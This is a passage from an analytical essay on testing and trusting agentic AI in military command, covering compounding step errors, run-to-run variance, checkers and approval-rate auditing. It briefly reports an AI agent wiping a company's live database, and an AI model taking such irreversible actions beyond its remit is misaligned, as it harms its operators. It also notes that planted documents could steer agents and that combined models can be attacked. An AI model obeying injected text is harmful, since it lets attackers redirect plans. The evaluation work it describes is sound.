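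One of his reasons for looking beyond reliability is that people pay less attention to machines that rarely fail, as the complacency experiments suggested. He cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable and that systems more prone to failure are typically safer. That is too strong as a general rule, because better software makes the team worse only if the share of errors the officer misses grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If an agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time and an alert officer catches nine errors in ten, 2 per cent of its outputs are errors the officer misses. If a better agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time and a bored officer catches nothing, that figure is 1 per cent. The team still improves because the error rate falls by a factor of 20, while the share of errors missed rises only by a factor of ten.

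His other reason is stronger. A model's accuracy score doesn't measure how well a staff uses the model. The staff can go wrong by misreading an accurate model's output, or do well with a mediocre model if they know when to doubt it.

### Whether fit can be measured before battle

Wargames can probably test much of this. The people playing the enemy can write down what they intend, so testers can check answers that they couldn't check in a war. To test adaptation, the organisers could change the enemy's plan halfway through and time how long each staff takes to notice. If they randomly assigned staffs to work with or without the agents, they could also find out whether the agents helped.

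But the result would be a track record from exercises, and commanders would still have to infer how the team would do in a war. A team could fit the habits of the people who usually play the enemy and do badly against anyone else. Measuring fit therefore has the same weakness as measuring reliability, because both use past cases to predict the next one.

Several of Pfaff's measures also depend on reliability directly. He proposes judging how well a system detects anomalies by its F1 score, which combines the predictive value of its alarms with its hit rate:

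F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

This includes false alarms again but weights each one the same as a miss, which few commanders would accept when a missed threat could be an ambush.

The measures of inference have a different weakness. Pfaff would have operators score how well each hypothesis explains the evidence. A competent enemy arranges the evidence to fit the wrong hypothesis, so a successful deception would score highly. Pfaff also recommends "cognitive resonance", which Putnoki and Orosz define as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's evolving preferences and expectations. A system that always told commanders what they already believed would score very highly on this measure. Pfaff warns that trust based on agreement with experience can reinforce people's biases, and his own measures need some protection against that.

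His ultimate test is whether an action achieved its goal, which is hard to reconcile with his point that a badly reasoned plan can succeed. He also compares a fighting force to a predator, which doesn't have to catch everything it chases. That standard is reasonable for scouting, but a commander who strikes the wrong building may kill the people inside, a far greater harm than the meal a predator loses by chasing the wrong animal.

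Pfaff describes fit as a complement to reliability, and this more modest version of his argument is sound. It gives good reasons to test the whole team and watch how it copes with surprises, but not to stop measuring whether the parts of a plan that have right answers are correct.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how far existing tests can support trust in agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices make eight assumptions about the system under test that hold less well for agents.

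| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent works out new sequences of actions |
| They know what the inputs will be | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The connected tools and systems stay the same | Tools and further agents can join later |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
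| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without any new software |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Parts that work alone are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free-form text that no tester specified |
| A person can understand the system and step in | The system is opaque, keeps changing and leaves little time |

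Richard and colleagues divide the case for fielding a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. They think agents weaken the argument most. Tests may be run honestly and produce correct results, but those results no longer support a conclusion about the system soldiers will use.

In one hypothetical scenario, a planning system works on a campaign over a long period and remembers earlier sessions. It delegates supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents, and a central agent combines their answers into complete plans.

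An agent with memory changes as it is used. Testers start it from a known state, but after weeks of use its memory also holds earlier options and its own conclusions. If it once inferred from a single report that a road was impassable and stored this as a fact, it may keep avoiding that road long after it is clear. The software version has not changed, so the usual rules do not require a new test.

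If someone connects a new database after testing, the agents will consult it when they judge that it would help, and their plans will then depend on information that no tester saw. They may also treat text in a retrieved document as an instruction, so an enemy who can get a document into the database might be able to influence the plan.

When a central agent delegates planning to other agents, their plans can conflict in ways that testing each agent separately would not reveal. The supply plan, the strikes and the collection plan may each be sound but rely on different dates or different positions for the same units. Staff officers doing this work would often have discovered the conflict by talking to each other, but now the central agent has to detect it.

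Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two models that each complied with fewer than 3 per cent of an attacker's requests produced unsafe output 43 per cent of the time when the attacker used them together. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not a planning task, so the figures don't carry over, but it is clear evidence that a combination of models can be unsafe even when each is safe on its own.

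### The narrower claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support a broad claim about how such a system will behave. They list ten narrower claims that testers might be able to support as methods mature. For example, testers could show that an agent is dependable in one stated role under stated conditions, that a separate program blocks forbidden actions before they happen, or that results vary from run to run only within a known range. Testers could also examine the steps an agent took, since unsafe steps can lead to an answer that looks fine.

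Some of this evidence can be gathered only while the system is in use. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was when it passed its tests, and give it a sample of the inputs that the fielded system receives. If their answers differ, the fielded system's accumulated memory may have changed its behaviour, and engineers can investigate even though nobody has changed the software. Evidence could also have an expiry date, after which someone has to renew it or withdraw permission to use the system.

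In their review, Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and tests, and did not run any tests. They used only public documents, so they may have missed better methods in classified programmes. Many of the remedies come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them for military command.

It may also be hard to apply even the narrow claims at scale. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence official who does not work on Agent Network described the many opportunities for people in the department to build their own agents. The official said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing them all will be nearly impossible. A claim about one role under stated conditions is useful only if somebody knows which agents are in use and what they are doing.

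### Fifty steps at 99 per cent

Vishal Sikka, a former executive at the software company SAP, argued in 2025 that some tasks are beyond language models because a model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, a piece of text about as long as a word. An agent can partly get around this limit by writing more tokens or by running an ordinary program for the hard calculation, but this usually adds steps at which mistakes can happen.

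If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability r, and the steps are independent, then the probability that all of them succeed is rⁿ. For 50 steps at 99 per cent,

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step therefore completes the whole task without an error only about 61 per cent of the time. To complete it without an error 99 per cent of the time, the agent could make an error in only about one step in 5,000.

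Checking can greatly reduce uncorrected errors. If a checker catches 90 per cent of errors as they happen and the agent corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and 95 per cent of tasks finish without an uncorrected error. If the checker is a copy of the same model and shares most of its blind spots, it might catch only 30 per cent of errors, and 70 per cent of tasks would finish without an uncorrected one. Richard and colleagues note a similar limit on checks between agents, which can catch a badly formed message but not a well-formed one with the wrong content.

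The checker will raise false alarms too. If it also flags 5 per cent of correct steps, it will raise about three flags in a 50-step task, and only about 15 per cent of those flags will mark real errors. An officer who has to review each flag faces the same difficulty as the operator of an oversensitive mine detector.

Recovery from an agent's mistake depends on whether someone can undo it. An agent that misreads a map can look again, but Illia Pashkov, founder of an AI company, gave Defense One the example of an agent that wiped a company's live database. Checks on irreversible actions therefore have to come before the agent acts.

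The steps of a real task are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose nine missions in ten are easy and the agent makes errors in only 0.1 per cent of their steps, while in the tenth it makes errors in 9.1 per cent. Average accuracy is still 99 per cent per step, and 86 per cent of missions now finish without an error, up from 61. But the agent completes less than 1 per cent of the hard missions without an error. A commander who saw mostly easy missions would form a high opinion of the agent, but an enemy would try to make its missions hard.

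### Right once or right every time

Average accuracy can also hide how often the same question gets different answers. Suppose a tester asks two agents the same 100 questions, ten times each, and both agents are right 97 per cent of the time. The first always gets the same 97 questions right and the other three wrong. The second gets 85 questions right every time and the other 15 right eight times in ten. If a question counts only when an agent gets it right all ten times, the first scores 97 per cent and the second 85 per cent.

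Someone who asked the second agent one of those 15 questions only once would probably get the correct answer and see no sign that asking again could produce a wrong one.

Real agents' results vary from one try to the next. Richard and colleagues cite one study in which agents' success rates differed substantially when they repeated the same tasks, and another in which language models' results varied even under settings that users expect to produce repeatable output.

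Plans are likely to vary more than short answers, because planning involves more steps and has more than one acceptable result. In the planning scenario above, two staffs could give the system the same problem and receive different options without either staff making a mistake. This variation is harmless if both plans are good, and predictable plans would help the enemy, but it is a serious problem if one plan leaves a unit without fuel. Testers therefore need to run the same problem many times and examine the worst plans as well as the average one.

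Comparing systems also requires repeated runs. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent methods for coordinating agents, which found that the reported effects of seven were smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. If a buyer tried two such systems once each, any difference in their results would mostly be due to chance.

Asking an AI agent for the plan five times and choosing the most common answer won't help a commander if all five runs start from the same outdated report.

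### What a rising approval rate can mean

Once a system is in service, the easiest evidence to collect is how often officers approve its recommendations. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so a rising approval rate may or may not reflect growing trust. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 recommendations in each column.

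| | At first | The agent improves | Officers check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Bad ones that officers reject | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Good ones that officers reject | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| **Approval rate** | 78% | 93% | 93% |
| Bad recommendations approved | 20 | 2 | 150 |

The approval rate rises from 78 to 93 per cent in both later columns, but officers approve two bad recommendations in one and 150 in the other.

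Richard and colleagues recommend recording each rejection and the reason for it. An officer who writes that a fuel figure is three days old has evidently read the plan. If officers start leaving the reason blank, they may have stopped looking closely. However, the share of rejections that are justified can be misleading. In the example, only 27 per cent of the careful officers' rejections are of bad recommendations, compared with 76 per cent for the careless ones, because the careful officers have few bad recommendations left to find. An auditor who looked only at this share would rate the careless officers higher, so the auditor also has to examine a random sample of approvals.

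Planted errors would give a more direct answer. Engineers already insert known faults into systems to test whether they are detected, and Richard and colleagues propose doing this to the messages between agents. An exercise team could test officers the same way, by adding recommendations with known flaws to the ones they review. Of 20 such errors, the careful officers in the example would catch about 18 and the careless ones about five, so a single exercise could tell the two groups apart.

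The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or officers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Officers who expect planted errors may also become more suspicious than usual and reject more good recommendations, so the team should count those rejections too. In live operations, a planted error would need an automatic block to keep anyone from acting on it, and the delay or confusion might still do harm, so most of this testing is safer in exercises.

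Exercises have to reproduce the pace of operations. Richard and colleagues describe a system that proposes new tasks for units as fast as their circumstances change, so officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is heaviest. An officer who catches 18 of 20 errors when the pace is slow may catch far fewer when options arrive within seconds.
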